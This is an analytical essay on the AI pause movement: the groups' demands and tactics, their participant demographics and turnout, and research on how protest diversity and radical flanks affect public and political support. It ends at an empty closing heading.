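# Demographic breadth, radical flanks and the effectiveness of AI pause advocacy

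## The campaign for an AI pause and the two questions it faces

An AI pause is a halt to building more capable frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) until developers meet set safety conditions. Most proposals are for an international halt, because a country or company that stopped alone would give its rivals an advantage. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause. Several small groups have since campaigned for a pause or something close to it, mainly in Europe and the United States. They worry chiefly about existential risk, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future.

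Organised concern about that risk began in a fairly closed world of AI researchers, rationalists (a community that grew up around online forums about clear reasoning, such as LessWrong) and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good using quantitative reasoning. Campaigners now want much wider public support. This has raised two questions. The first is whether a narrow base limits what a movement can achieve. The second is whether groups that go further than the rest, by blocking doors or demanding a permanent ban, help or hurt the more moderate groups.

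### The groups, their demands and their tactics

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. It began as a chat server and is now a federation of national chapters. In its formal proposal, PauseAI (2024) calls for a treaty signed by every UN member state and an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers would need the agency's approval for large training runs, and could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety. A model counts as more powerful if it has more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if its expected abilities exceed GPT-4's. Frontier models passed GPT-4 long ago, so the proposal, read literally, would now stop all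 frontier training. It exempts narrow systems, such as software that reads medical images. PauseAI also accepts that nobody may ever learn to make powerful general systems safe, in which case it says their training should never resume.

PauseAI pursues this large demand by ordinary means. Its volunteers write to legislators, meet them, hold conferences and march with police-friendly placards. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, draw on the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who held that a lasting movement needs citizens, reformers, rebels and "change agents". They cast PauseAI as a change agent, which organises the majority, and treat its protests as a way to show politicians how many voters care. They report that the organisation had spent less than $600,000 since 2023 and had a presence in more than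 15 countries by mid-2026.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist. According to *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, it wants a global treaty to prevent smarter-than-human AI until people know how to make it safe, and it also lobbies for state and federal safeguards. Much of its work is sending volunteers to meet congressional staff. Its tone is sharper than its sister organisation's. Elmore publicly rebukes people who work for AI companies. Alvaro Cuba, the group's development director, defended this in a reply to da Rui and Fournes as a way of confronting those employees with the belief that advancing AI is morally wrong.

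Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 out of an informal network called No AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of tasks). According to PauseAI, as quoted by Transformer, the pair broke away because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. PauseAI and No AGI had previously held a joint protest at OpenAI's headquarters, which drew dozens of people, according to The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office*. Stop AI wants governments to ban AGI permanently, and describes itself as a non-violent civil resistance organisation. Its best-known tactic is blocking the entrances to OpenAI's offices, which has led to arrests. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) traced the approach to British environmental groups such as Extinction Rebellion and Just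 Stop Oil.

ControlAI, by contrast, does not organise demonstrations. It grew out of Conjecture, Connor Leahy's AI company, in 2023, and works through advertising and private meetings with politicians. It once hired a blimp to fly over an international AI summit. It has mainly asked British legislators to sign a statement on AI's extinction risk, and Transformer judged ControlAI's most notable achievement to be the signatures it collected from members of both Houses of Parliament.

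The newest campaign, Stop the AI Race, asks for the least. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, organised its march of 21 March 2026 past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Stop The AI Race (2026) asked only that each chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other laboratory does the same. A company that made this promise would not have to pause until all its rivals had made it too. The organisers noted that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said in January that he was open to the idea. In September the campaign went further and called on San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to enforce a pause within the city.

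A group can be radical in what it asks for, in how it asks, or in both. PauseAI wants to stop the AI industry's central activity worldwide, but it obeys the law. Stop AI demands more, though perhaps not as much more as the words "ban" and "pause" suggest, since PauseAI accepts that its pause might never end. The main difference between the two groups is that Stop AI blocks doors and PauseAI does not. An experiment that compares a blockade with a lawful march is therefore a poor guide to how the public responds when a law-abiding group makes an ambitious demand.

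### Who takes part

The movement's narrow origins were partly deliberate. People worried about AI extinction risk long preferred to work with researchers, company executives and officials, and some feared that publicity would set off a race to build the technology. That fear had some basis, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, because Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* brought the worry to general readers and helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But when a 2024 survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the community's biggest mistakes, insularity was among the main complaints.

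Many of the pause campaign's leaders come from that world or close to it. Elmore and Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, both have backgrounds in effective altruism and AI safety. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, worked in deep learning for about ten years. Benjamin Schmidt, who helps lead the German chapter, studied computer science and gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026). The organisation's *FAQ* describes most of PauseAI's members as techno-optimists, many of them involved in developing AI.

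Much less is known about ordinary members and marchers. No pause group appears to have published a demographic survey of its members, and no researcher appears to have surveyed a pause march. The closest evidence is a journalist's description in Transformer of the March 2026 crowd in San Francisco as "mostly men, very earnest, and nearly all white". A reporter can judge gender and race by eye, but not class, education, religion or party. The description also covers only one afternoon, in the city with the world's densest concentration of AI workers.

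Other scraps of evidence suggest a more mixed following, at least in opinion. *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* quotes an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that about half the participants came from "our conspiracy", a joking reference to the AI safety community, and half from groups of the kind that oppose data centres. A founding director of PauseAI Australia guessed that about half of those who join there care much less about extinction than about other AI risks or grievances. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the chapter's account of its own progress, reports that a large fraction of members had never taken part in grassroots advocacy before. None of this evidence covers sex or ethnicity. The claim that the campaign has a narrow base is well supported for its leaders but only plausible for everyone else.

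### Turnout

London has the clearest record of growth. Only Miller and one other man attended the first PauseAI UK protest, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023, Miller said in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Two years later, the chapter's largest protest so far had drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies at King's Cross. The organisers called it the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI. They also reported that PauseAI and its partner Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI already causes, turned out in equal numbers, which puts PauseAI's contingent at about 150 at most.

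A bigger march followed on 21 November 2026, from the BBC to Downing Street, though how much bigger is unclear. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Agency, reported hundreds of marchers in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, and again two days later in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. Mills (2026) gives a figure of "around 1,000" in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, on a small specialist news site. No established outlet appears to have reported that figure, so "hundreds" is the safer description. PauseAI UK estimates that attendance at its protests has doubled very roughly every seven months. At that pace, 300 people in February would have become a little over 700 by late November, which is consistent with either report.

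Attendance in San Francisco has not followed such a curve. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported "dozens" at the March 2026 protest, the organisers' event page listed 189 people as having gone, and Transformer gave a range from a few dozen to a couple of hundred. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen people at a rally the same campaign called at short notice for the morning of Thursday 17 September.

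That small rally came at a time of unusual public interest in extinction risk, raised by resignations from AI laboratories in September 2026, above all the researcher Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that a further warning from inside Anthropic prompted that month's Downing Street protest. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. Only hundreds marched in November, which suggests that few of the people who sign up to a campaign will also march.

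### Breadth, radical flanks and four outcomes

Campaigners who call for a broader movement can mean different things. Breadth of participants is how much the people taking part differ in sex, age, class, ethnicity, religion, region and party. Breadth of allies is how many different kinds of organisation campaign together, and breadth of issues is how many different grievances a campaign takes up. The February march in London became broader in allies and issues when Pull the Plug joined it. Nobody recorded whether its participants were more varied.

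These can conflict. PauseAI UK keeps to a single issue to attract a wider range of participants, hoping to stay acceptable to supporters of every party. The novelist Robin Sloan wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that the precise demand attracted him, and that a march against AI in general would not have. Other advocates think jobs, surveillance and children's safety are the issues that will bring people out. The commentator Anton Leicht objected, in an interview with Transformer, that a movement which takes up everyone's complaint may end up dropping extinction risk, the one thing it set out to address.

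Breadth is also easy to confuse with size. Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. She was asking for more supporters, which leaves open the harder question of whether ten thousand varied supporters would help her more than ten thousand similar ones.

A radical flank is a group whose tactics or demands are clearly more extreme than those of the other, moderate groups in its movement. The label is relative. Stop AI is a radical flank to PauseAI because of its tactics, while PauseAI, which calls for a worldwide halt, may itself look like one to a think tank that wants better safety testing. The radical flank effect is the change that a radical flank causes in a moderate group's support or success. It is positive if the moderate group gains and negative if it loses.

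PauseAI's leaders seem to expect radical activists both to help and to harm the movement. da Rui and Fournes include radical activists who widen the range of acceptable opinion among the parts of the movement that need each other. They also say their own organisation could fail by becoming associated with violent or illegal factions, and that the damage would be catastrophic unless they acted fast. One reader replied that the public would not distinguish even PauseAI from PauseAI US, whatever disclaimers they issued, because they share a name. Elsewhere, PauseAI is more confident, telling prospective members that there is no evidence that protest backfires unless it is violent.

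Whether any of this "works" depends on the outcome in view, and studies of protest often run four of them together:

- support for a group, meaning whether people like it, trust it or would join it;
- support for its policy;
- salience, meaning how much attention and importance the public or politicians give the issue;
- changes in law or in what companies do.

Opinion of protesters, support for their demand and attention to the issue can move in different directions. A commuter may detest the people blocking a road but agree with their demand and think about the subject more than before. For AI, support for the policy was ahead of the other two. PauseAI cited American polls from its early years with 64% to 69% in favour of a pause, when its protests drew dozens of people. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, Stop AI's organisers cited a poll in which 63% of Americans wanted regulators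 to prevent superintelligent AI, but added that most people probably did not feel strongly about it yet, since answering a poll requires no commitment.

Changes in conduct are the hardest to credit to a campaign. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not given the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but the timing alone does not show that it changed Google's decision.

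## Theories of why breadth and radical flanks should matter

The sociologist Charles Tilly and the political economist Susanne Lohmann give different reasons why varied supporters might help a campaign more than the same number of similar ones. Tilly studied what makes a protest impress onlookers, and Lohmann studied what politicians can rationally learn from turnout.

### Tilly's scorecard and the addition of diversity

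Tilly (1993), in *Social Movements as Historically Specific Clusters of Political Performances*, traced the modern social movement to Britain between the 1760s and the 1820s. Ruling classes at the time dismissed inconvenient demands by saying that the protesters were a handful of malcontents, that most people in the protesters' position disagreed with them, or that they wanted something impossible. Protesters countered these claims by using marches, petitions and mass meetings to display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Tilly (2004), in *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, gave examples of each: neat clothes and clergy for worthiness, matching badges and singing for unity, signatures and full streets for numbers, and marching in foul weather for commitment.

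Tilly multiplied worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment together, so a movement that scores close to zero on any one of them loses its standing, even if it does well on the rest. Otherwise, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. A few people who accept arrest outside OpenAI's offices show great commitment, which may compensate for their small number, though some observers will think less of their worthiness. Politicians should care about the combined score because a convincing display suggests that the support will last and affect how people vote.

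The four criteria do not directly cover who the protesters are, so Wouters and Walgrave (2015), in *(De)mobilizing Description?*, added diversity as a fifth. A diverse crowd has participants from all walks of life, from both the left and the right, or whom nobody would expect, such as elderly people at a youth demonstration. Such a crowd is hard to dismiss as a handful of malcontents. It can also be united if its members make the same demands, as when nurses, priests and programmers all carry the same placard.

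Such crowds seem to be unusual. Wouters and Walgrave had five people rate 544 television news reports of protests held in Brussels between 2003 and 2010. On a scale from 5 to 25, the protests averaged about 19 for unity but only 12.5 for diversity. Many demonstrations bring together people who share a special interest, such as workers at a factory that is laying off staff. That is also a reason to add diversity to the other four scores, as Wouters and Walgrave did, rather than multiply them, as Tilly's formula would suggest. If the scores were multiplied, a completely uniform crowd would have no influence, but steelworkers and farmers have often had plenty.

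Diversity might also work through identification, an observer's sense of being similar to the activists or on their side. *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019) makes this argument and tests it experimentally. If observers warm to people like themselves, a diverse crowd should appeal to more of them.

### Lohmann's signalling model

In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, Lohmann (1993) asked why a politician should pay any attention to turnout, given that some people will protest whatever the facts. In Lohmann's model, each person has some private information and decides whether protesting is worth it. The political leader sees only how many people turn out.

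Much of what people know never reaches the leader. Some people with extreme preferences protest whatever they know, to push the leader their way. Others stay at home and hope that the leader will decide in ignorance. People who are nearly indifferent between the policies also stay at home, because protesting is not worth the trouble. Only the people Lohmann called activist moderates care enough to act and decide whether to protest based on what they know. The leader discounts the turnout expected from extremists, estimates how many activist moderates are in the crowd, and changes policy only if that estimate passes a threshold.

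Lohmann uses "extremist" to describe a person's preferences, not their tactics. A polite volunteer who would march against AI in any circumstances counts as an extremist.

Some invented numbers show how much the identity of the protesters can matter. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that concern about AI is widespread among voters. The usual activists will protest with probability 0.9 if concern is widespread and 0.8 if it is not. When they do protest, Bayes' rule gives the legislator's new estimate:

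(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 33%

Now suppose that a church or union group protests instead. It does so with probability 0.4 if concern is widespread and only 0.1 if it is not:

(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 63%

The church group is less likely than the activists to protest, whether or not concern is widespread. Its protest is far more informative, however, because it is four times as likely when concern is widespread as when it is not. For the activists, that ratio is only 1.125. If each group decided independently, about twelve activist groups would have to protest to change the legislator's belief as much as the one church group does. Groups that share members and mailing lists do not decide independently, so in practice twelve would not be enough.

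If the activists stayed at home, however, the legislator's estimate would drop from 30% to about 18%, because even the people who nearly always protest would not have turned out.

In this example, the legislator responds to how surprising the protesters are, which is not quite the same as how demographically varied they are. A crowd of habitual protesters from every region and age group would be varied but would tell the legislator little. A church group that joined every campaign in town would soon stop being surprising. Some narrow groups, however, should be very persuasive. An engineer whose salary depends on frontier AI has an obvious reason not to march against it, so the technical members of the founding community may help the campaign more than that community's reputation for insularity suggests. Their turnout will count for little, though, once politicians see them as regular protesters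 rather than insiders acting against their own interests.

Protesting takes time and effort, so a protest can show legislators a strength of feeling that polls miss. Lohmann's threshold also implies that a campaign could become broader for years without any change in policy, and that policy could then change quite suddenly.

### The case for a narrow base

One advantage of a homogeneous movement is easier recruitment. *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) studies how protest spreads between people who know each other, using data on more than 7,000 participants in 48 demonstrations across Europe. Earlier research had found that being asked by an acquaintance is a key reason people take part. A community whose members already share houses, offices and online forums can therefore fill its first few marches quickly and with little effort.

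People tend to know others like themselves, so a movement that recruits only through its members' friends will keep much the same makeup. An alliance with a church or union can help, because the members of those organisations can ask their own friends to join. A broader range of allies could therefore bring in a broader range of participants. However, Olzak and Ryo remarked in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement* that sociologists often assert that a diversity of organisations helps a movement but rarely test this.

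Similar people also find it easier to agree on a demand, and a clear demand may be easier to win. Mueller (2022), in *Crowd Cohesion and Protest Outcomes*, argued that decision-makers find a cohesive message easier to understand and so more persuasive. Mueller compared two British campaigns from around 2010. Take Back Parliament asked for a more proportional voting system and got a referendum, although not proportional representation. Occupy London asked for redistribution, clean energy, better health services and much else, and got no major response. Some members of Parliament said they could not work out what the Occupiers wanted. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the Liberal Democrats, who had long wanted electoral reform, had just entered government. Mueller's larger comparison, of 97 protests in Europe and Latin America, is better evidence. Crowds whose members gave similar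 reasons for attending were more likely to win concessions within three years, after controls for other differences between the protests.

Mueller measured what protesters wanted, not who they were, so the finding is evidence against breadth of issues but not against breadth of participants. PauseAI UK's policy of keeping to one issue while seeking supporters from every party fits this well in principle, but different people tend to bring different grievances. A union may want protection for jobs and a parents' group may want limits on chatbots, and either could reasonably ask what it would gain from marching about extinction. As a compromise, Mueller suggests taking the demands one at a time, so that each event has a single theme.

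The political theorist Peter Levine views internal differences more favourably. In *the value of diversity and discussion within social movements*, he argues that movements need scale, pluralism, unity and depth (learning and growth among participants), and that they can combine pluralism with unity only through a lot of discussion. That sounds right, but discussion takes up volunteers' time, which a group that already agrees can spend on something else.

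### How a radical flank could help or harm moderate groups

A group can be radical in its demands, tactics, rhetoric, ideology or refusal to compromise, according to Chenoweth and Schock's *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (2015). A radical flank could affect moderate groups by changing how the public sees them, how officials bargain with them, how much news coverage the issue gets, or how willing people are to take part.

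A radical group can affect how the public sees a moderate one through contrast, in which the moderate group looks more reasonable beside the radical one, or assimilation, in which people judge the moderate group by the radical one's conduct. Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, explain these two ideas from social psychology with the inclusion/exclusion model. When people judge something, they form a temporary mental picture of it. Information they include in the picture pulls their judgement towards it, while information they leave out can become a standard of comparison, which pushes their judgement the other way.

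In an early test, *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*, the two psychologists asked some of their 32 student participants to name politicians who had been involved in a scandal. These students then rated politicians in general as less trustworthy than the other students did, but rated three particular politicians as more trustworthy. A disgraced minister lowers the rating of politicians in general because the minister is one of them, but makes a different, named politician look better by comparison. The sample was tiny, but *Context effects in political judgement* reports a similar pattern with 146 German students in its main experiment. Thinking about a highly respected politician improved their opinion of the politician's party when the task led them to count the politician as part of it, and worsened their opinion when the task led them to leave the politician out.

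For AI, this means a single blockade could help and harm pause advocacy at the same time. Someone who has just watched Stop AI block a door might think worse of "AI protesters" and better of PauseAI. Two polls taken that week could give opposite results just because one measured views of the movement and the other measured views of a named group.

The effect of a radical flank therefore depends a great deal on whether observers can tell the groups apart. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found contrast in the two experiments reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They expect contrast when people learn about the two groups close together in time, as their participants did, or when the moderate group publicly separates itself from the radical one. They expect assimilation to be more likely when the gap is longer or when opponents persuade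 the public that the groups are really one. A shared name, like that of PauseAI and PauseAI US, presumably also makes assimilation more likely.

Simpson and colleagues also propose how contrast leads to support. Most people think of themselves as reasonable, so if a radical flank makes a moderate group look more reasonable, people will feel more similar to that group, identify with it more and support it more. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues) likewise found that identification drives the effect. In one of its two experiments, people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the activists' tactics. *Reducing context effects by adding context information* (Bless, Igou and colleagues) found that both contrast and assimilation shrank when people had further examples in mind. A radical flank therefore probably helps or harms a movement most while the public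 can name few of its other groups.

Radicals can give moderate groups bargaining leverage even if the public notices nothing. Officials or companies may deal with a moderate group because they would rather not deal with the radicals, or because the radicals have created a crisis that somebody has to settle. Chenoweth and Schock cite several historical claims of this kind. The political scientist Jo Freeman argued that lesbian and socialist feminists increased the bargaining power of mainstream organisations such as the National Organization for Women, and labour historians have noted that American employers and politicians began to negotiate over the eight-hour day only after more radical socialist unions had organised. Leverage can also show up as money. According to Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, the sociologist Herbert Haines looked for it in the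 outside funding of civil rights groups.

Leverage works only if officials can tell the groups apart, which is easier for a legislator who has met both than for someone watching the news. Officials must also believe that a concession will reduce the trouble. This is doubtful with Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban and would have little reason to stop protesting after a smaller concession. PauseAI also might not be the group that benefits. To an official who wants the protests to stop, a think tank asking for better safety tests may seem much easier to satisfy than a group asking for a worldwide halt.

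Disruption can also raise salience by attracting news coverage, which most protests get little of. Police recorded 4,582 protests in Brussels during the years that Wouters and Walgrave studied, and only 544, about 12%, reached the two main Flemish evening news programmes. Wouters and Walgrave observe that journalists favour unusual events, so people who glue themselves to a door should have a better chance of coverage than people who stand outside it. The coverage could raise salience even if viewers cannot tell one group from another. But earlier studies found that reporters tend to focus on how protesters behave and neglect their grievance, so a blockade might make Stop AI better known without making anyone think harder about AI.

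Radical action can also reduce participation. Boyer, Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of Protests in the Digital Age*, model this as a choice between staying at home, protesting peacefully and protesting violently. In slightly simplified notation, a person who protests peacefully gets

θ + αP − βV − c

where θ is how much that person wants to protest, P is the number of peaceful protesters, V is the number of violent ones and c is the cost of taking part. Both α and β are positive. Each extra peaceful protester therefore makes peaceful protest more attractive, and each violent one makes it less so. Violent protesters gain from company of either kind. The largest coalitions need both moderates and radicals, but once the radicals turn violent the moderates start to leave, and those who remain are more radical on average.

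Boyer and colleagues found something like this in the French Yellow Vest movement. It began with mostly peaceful roadblocks in November 2018, then became more violent, smaller and less popular. About half of its later radicalisation on Facebook came from moderates leaving the discussions, and the other half from individuals becoming more extreme. The figures cover only online discussions, because nobody had tracked individual protesters in the street. The model is also about violence, and peaceful marchers may object much less to a non-violent blockade.

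Public backlash can also cost a movement its allies, or support for the policy itself. The authorities may respond with arrests or restrictions that affect both moderates and radicals. *Waves of Contention*, which compares the American civil rights, animal rights and AIDS movements, concludes that a radical flank does not help before or at the height of a wave of protest if state repression is significant, and that loosely organised radicals seem to provoke such repression. Repression sometimes rebounds on the government, which civil resistance researchers call backfire. But Chenoweth and Schock explain that this usually happens only if the protesters have stayed peaceful, because the public has less sympathy for people who fought.

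All these mechanisms can operate at once. Chenoweth and Schock point out that violent flanks might have no average effect because they help some movements and harm others, because their benefits and costs cancel out within a single movement, or because other factors matter more. So a finding of no average effect would not show that a radical flank was harmless to a particular group. It is more useful to check what effect each mechanism should have, and under what conditions.

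| Mechanism | When it should be strongest | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity with unity | Observers see varied people making one demand | More identification with the group and more support for it |
| Surprising participants | Politicians did not expect these people to protest | Politicians think concern is more widespread; policy changes only past a threshold |
| Narrow base | Members know each other and agree already | Quick early growth and a clear demand, but few recruits from outside |
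| Contrast | Observers see the groups as separate and compare them directly | More support for the moderate group |
| Assimilation | Observers treat the groups as one | Less support for the moderate group |
| Leverage | Officials can tell the groups apart and expect a deal to reduce disruption | Meetings, money or concessions for moderates, even if public opinion does not move |
| Attention | Tactics are unusual and news coverage explains the demand | Higher salience, with or without more support |
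| Backlash or repression | Radicals use violence, or the authorities punish all groups alike | Lower turnout, fewer allies and possibly less support for the policy |

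## Experiments on how audiences judge who is protesting

Real marches are poor tests of whether diversity helps. A crowd of nurses, pensioners and programmers is probably larger and better organised than a crowd of programmers alone, so any success might be due entirely to its size and organisation. Experimenters avoid this problem by writing fictional news reports about a protest, varying the features of the crowd independently of each other, and randomly assigning participants to different versions. If one version gets a better reception on average, the difference must come from either what the experimenters changed or chance.

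### Politicians' reactions

Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, ran an experiment with 269 Belgian politicians. Nearly all were members of the national or regional parliaments, but the sample also included twelve ministers and six party leaders. About 65% of those contacted took part, a high rate for such busy people. Interviewers visited them in their offices in spring 2015 and showed each two fictional television news items, about a minute long, on a demonstration in Brussels for a quicker and more humane asylum procedure.

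The official demand was the same in every clip. Tilly's four criteria and diversity each had a high and a low version, which made 32 possible clips. After each one, the politicians answered questions on scales from 0 to 10 about how much the issue held their attention, how far they sympathised and agreed with the protesters, and whether they would act, for example by asking a question in parliament. The table shows how many points the high version of each feature added. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

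| Feature | Low version | High version | Salience | Agreement | Intended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | About 500 people, fewer than expected | More than 5,000, more than expected | 0.35* | 0.28* | 0.44* |
| Unity | Several messages, including peace in Syria | One message, on asylum | 0.28* | 0.35* | 0.35* |
| Worthiness | Broken windows, scuffles and arrests | Calm, with no incidents | 0.03 | 0.38* | 0.12 |
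| Commitment | No further action planned | Second march in a row, with another planned | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Diversity | Mainly Afghan and African asylum-seekers | Many associations, and Belgians beside the asylum-seekers | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

Only numbers and unity affected all three outcomes, and their effects were small, at roughly 0.12 to 0.16 standard deviations each. A protest that was high on all four of Tilly's criteria scored 6.4 for agreement, compared with 5.3 for one that was low on all four. The politicians' existing views mattered much more. The model predicted a salience score of 9.4 for a French-speaking, left-wing asylum specialist with the most favourable views, and 3.0 for that politician's opposite. But politicians of all persuasions responded to the features of the protest in much the same way.

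Wouters and Walgrave left the figures for diversity out of the article, partly for lack of space. They varied diversity in the same balanced way as the other features, so their estimate was presumably about as precise, with a standard error of around 0.1. A non-significant result would mean an estimated effect smaller than about 0.2 points, which is compatible with a true effect as large as that of unity. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that diversity impresses politicians, but does not rule out a modest effect.

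The clips described the more diverse crowd as having both more kinds of people and more kinds of organisation, so the experiment could not separate breadth of participants from breadth of allies. They also described the larger crowd as larger than expected. In Lohmann's model, the surprise is what should change a politician's mind, so a crowd of 5,000 that everyone had predicted might have impressed these politicians less.

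The result for unity is easier to interpret. The unrelated demand in the low-unity clips was for peace in Syria, which hardly any Belgian politician would oppose. It still reduced support for the protesters, apparently because it made their message less clear. A pause march that added a popular but unrelated demand could lose support in the same way, which fits Mueller's finding about cohesive crowds.

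Politicians may care less about who is protesting when they already agree with the demand. Leuschner (2024) designed an experiment with 1,124 Swedish local politicians that varied both the protesters and their demands. Leuschner expected politicians to respond more readily to demands close to their own views, even from protesters unlike themselves, because a protest gives them no electoral mandate and they must justify their response to the public and to party colleagues. If that is right, whether protesters resemble a legislator should matter little when the legislator already wants to regulate AI.

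### Citizens' reactions

Ordinary viewers seem to care more about who is marching. In *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019), Ruud Wouters, who had also worked on the study of politicians, showed manipulated television reports to citizens in Belgium and the United States. The Belgian experiment again used an asylum demonstration, and its sample was representative, according to Wouters in *Getting Public Opinion on their Side?*. The American one used a Black Lives Matter protest against police brutality. In both countries, viewers were more supportive when the protesters were diverse, well behaved and united. Size and commitment had no similarly consistent effect. An article in Resilience called the effect of good behaviour on Belgian support "big". As with the politicians, viewers' existing opinions strongly influenced how they judged the protesters.

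Wouters expected diversity to help partly by making viewers identify with the protesters. According to Levine, Wouters also expected a mixed crowd to suggest that the grievance concerns everyone, whereas a uniform one may seem to be pursuing its own interests. The American experiment supported the first explanation, since the features that raised support did so partly by increasing identification. This evidence is weaker than the main result because Wouters assigned the clips at random but could not assign identification at random. Viewers may have identified with the crowd because they found its case convincing. Levine also reports that adding white participants made the protest more appealing to white viewers but did not change Black viewers' opinions. Identification would predict this, since Black viewers could already see people like themselves in the crowd.

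Diversity has its own effect on citizens' first reactions. Wouters varied the crowd's composition separately from its size and message, so larger numbers or greater unity cannot explain the extra support. No such effect has shown up clearly among politicians. But a significant result for citizens and a non-significant one for politicians do not prove that the two audiences differ, especially when the estimate for politicians may be imprecise. If they do differ, it could be because citizens consider whether the protesters are like them, while politicians consider how many votes are at stake.

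A broader review of protest research, summarised in Faunalytics' *What Makes A Successful Protest Movement?*, suggests, on limited evidence, that greater diversity improves a movement's chances of success. One policymaker interviewed for the review named size as the most important factor.

Making people like a crowd is also easier than making them support its policy. In another experiment, researchers showed people a photograph of either a mostly white or a mostly Black protest for police reform, then asked whether they supported eight possible reforms. The crowd's racial make-up made no difference to support for the reforms.

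### When the same march looks more violent

Diversity can also change how observers perceive a protest, as the political scientists Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts showed in experiments published in 2022. They had 2,269 Americans read a short news article about protesters who marched, blocked traffic or destroyed police cars. Names and a photograph indicated whether the protesters were white or Black. Participants then rated how violent the protest was, from 0 to 10.

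In the United States, participants rated white protesters who marched at about 2.8 for perceived violence. Ratings were 0.24 points higher on average when the protesters were Black, nearly as large an increase as the 0.27 points from replacing a march with a traffic blockade. The gap between groups was wider in Israel, where Manekin and Mitts surveyed 3,063 people. Participants there rated Ethiopian Jews 0.43 points higher than white Jewish protesters and Arabs 0.62 points higher, while blocking traffic added only 0.25. These gaps were largest for peaceful protests. When protesters destroyed property, participants judged Black and white Americans, or Arab and white Jewish Israelis, about equally violent.

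Because the first articles gave no cause for the protest, participants may have imagined a more threatening one for minority protesters. Manekin and Mitts tested this with a second round in June 2020, during the mass protests over police violence, when white and Black Americans were marching for the same cause. This time, 3,013 Americans and 3,465 Israelis read articles saying that the protest was either about layoffs or about racism and police brutality. Participants still rated minority protesters as more violent. In the United States, Black protesters seemed more violent when they campaigned for racial justice than when they campaigned against layoffs, but the cause did not affect how people saw white protesters.

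Some articles also mentioned that the protesters had committed to non-violence. This helped white American protesters, but its effect for Black Americans was not statistically significant. Protesters who most need people to believe they will stay peaceful may therefore benefit least from promising it.

The first American result is less certain than the Israeli ones because the 0.24-point difference was barely statistically significant. In the second round, the American difference was 0.35 points and clearly significant.

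Manekin and Mitts also linked this bias to the historical record, in which they counted about one in five non-violent campaigns by ethnic minorities succeeding between 1946 and 2006, compared with one in two by majorities. In *Resistance is Not Futile*, Bivens and Thurber (2026) also found, using new data, that campaigns made up only of excluded groups succeed less often than those made up only of privileged ones. However, they found that minorities have still done better with non-violent tactics than with violent ones, so the bias is not a reason to give up peaceful protest.

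Protesters' gender also affects how audiences judge them. *The Effect of Protesters' Gender on Public Reactions to Protests* (Naunov 2025) found that people saw protests with many women as less violent, and less deserving of repression, than protests dominated by men. But they thought feminists deserved more repression than women who presented themselves in traditionally feminine ways, even though they expected both to be equally peaceful. The same demographic change can therefore help or hurt a protest, depending on what else observers believe about the protesters.

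### What this means for advice to diversify

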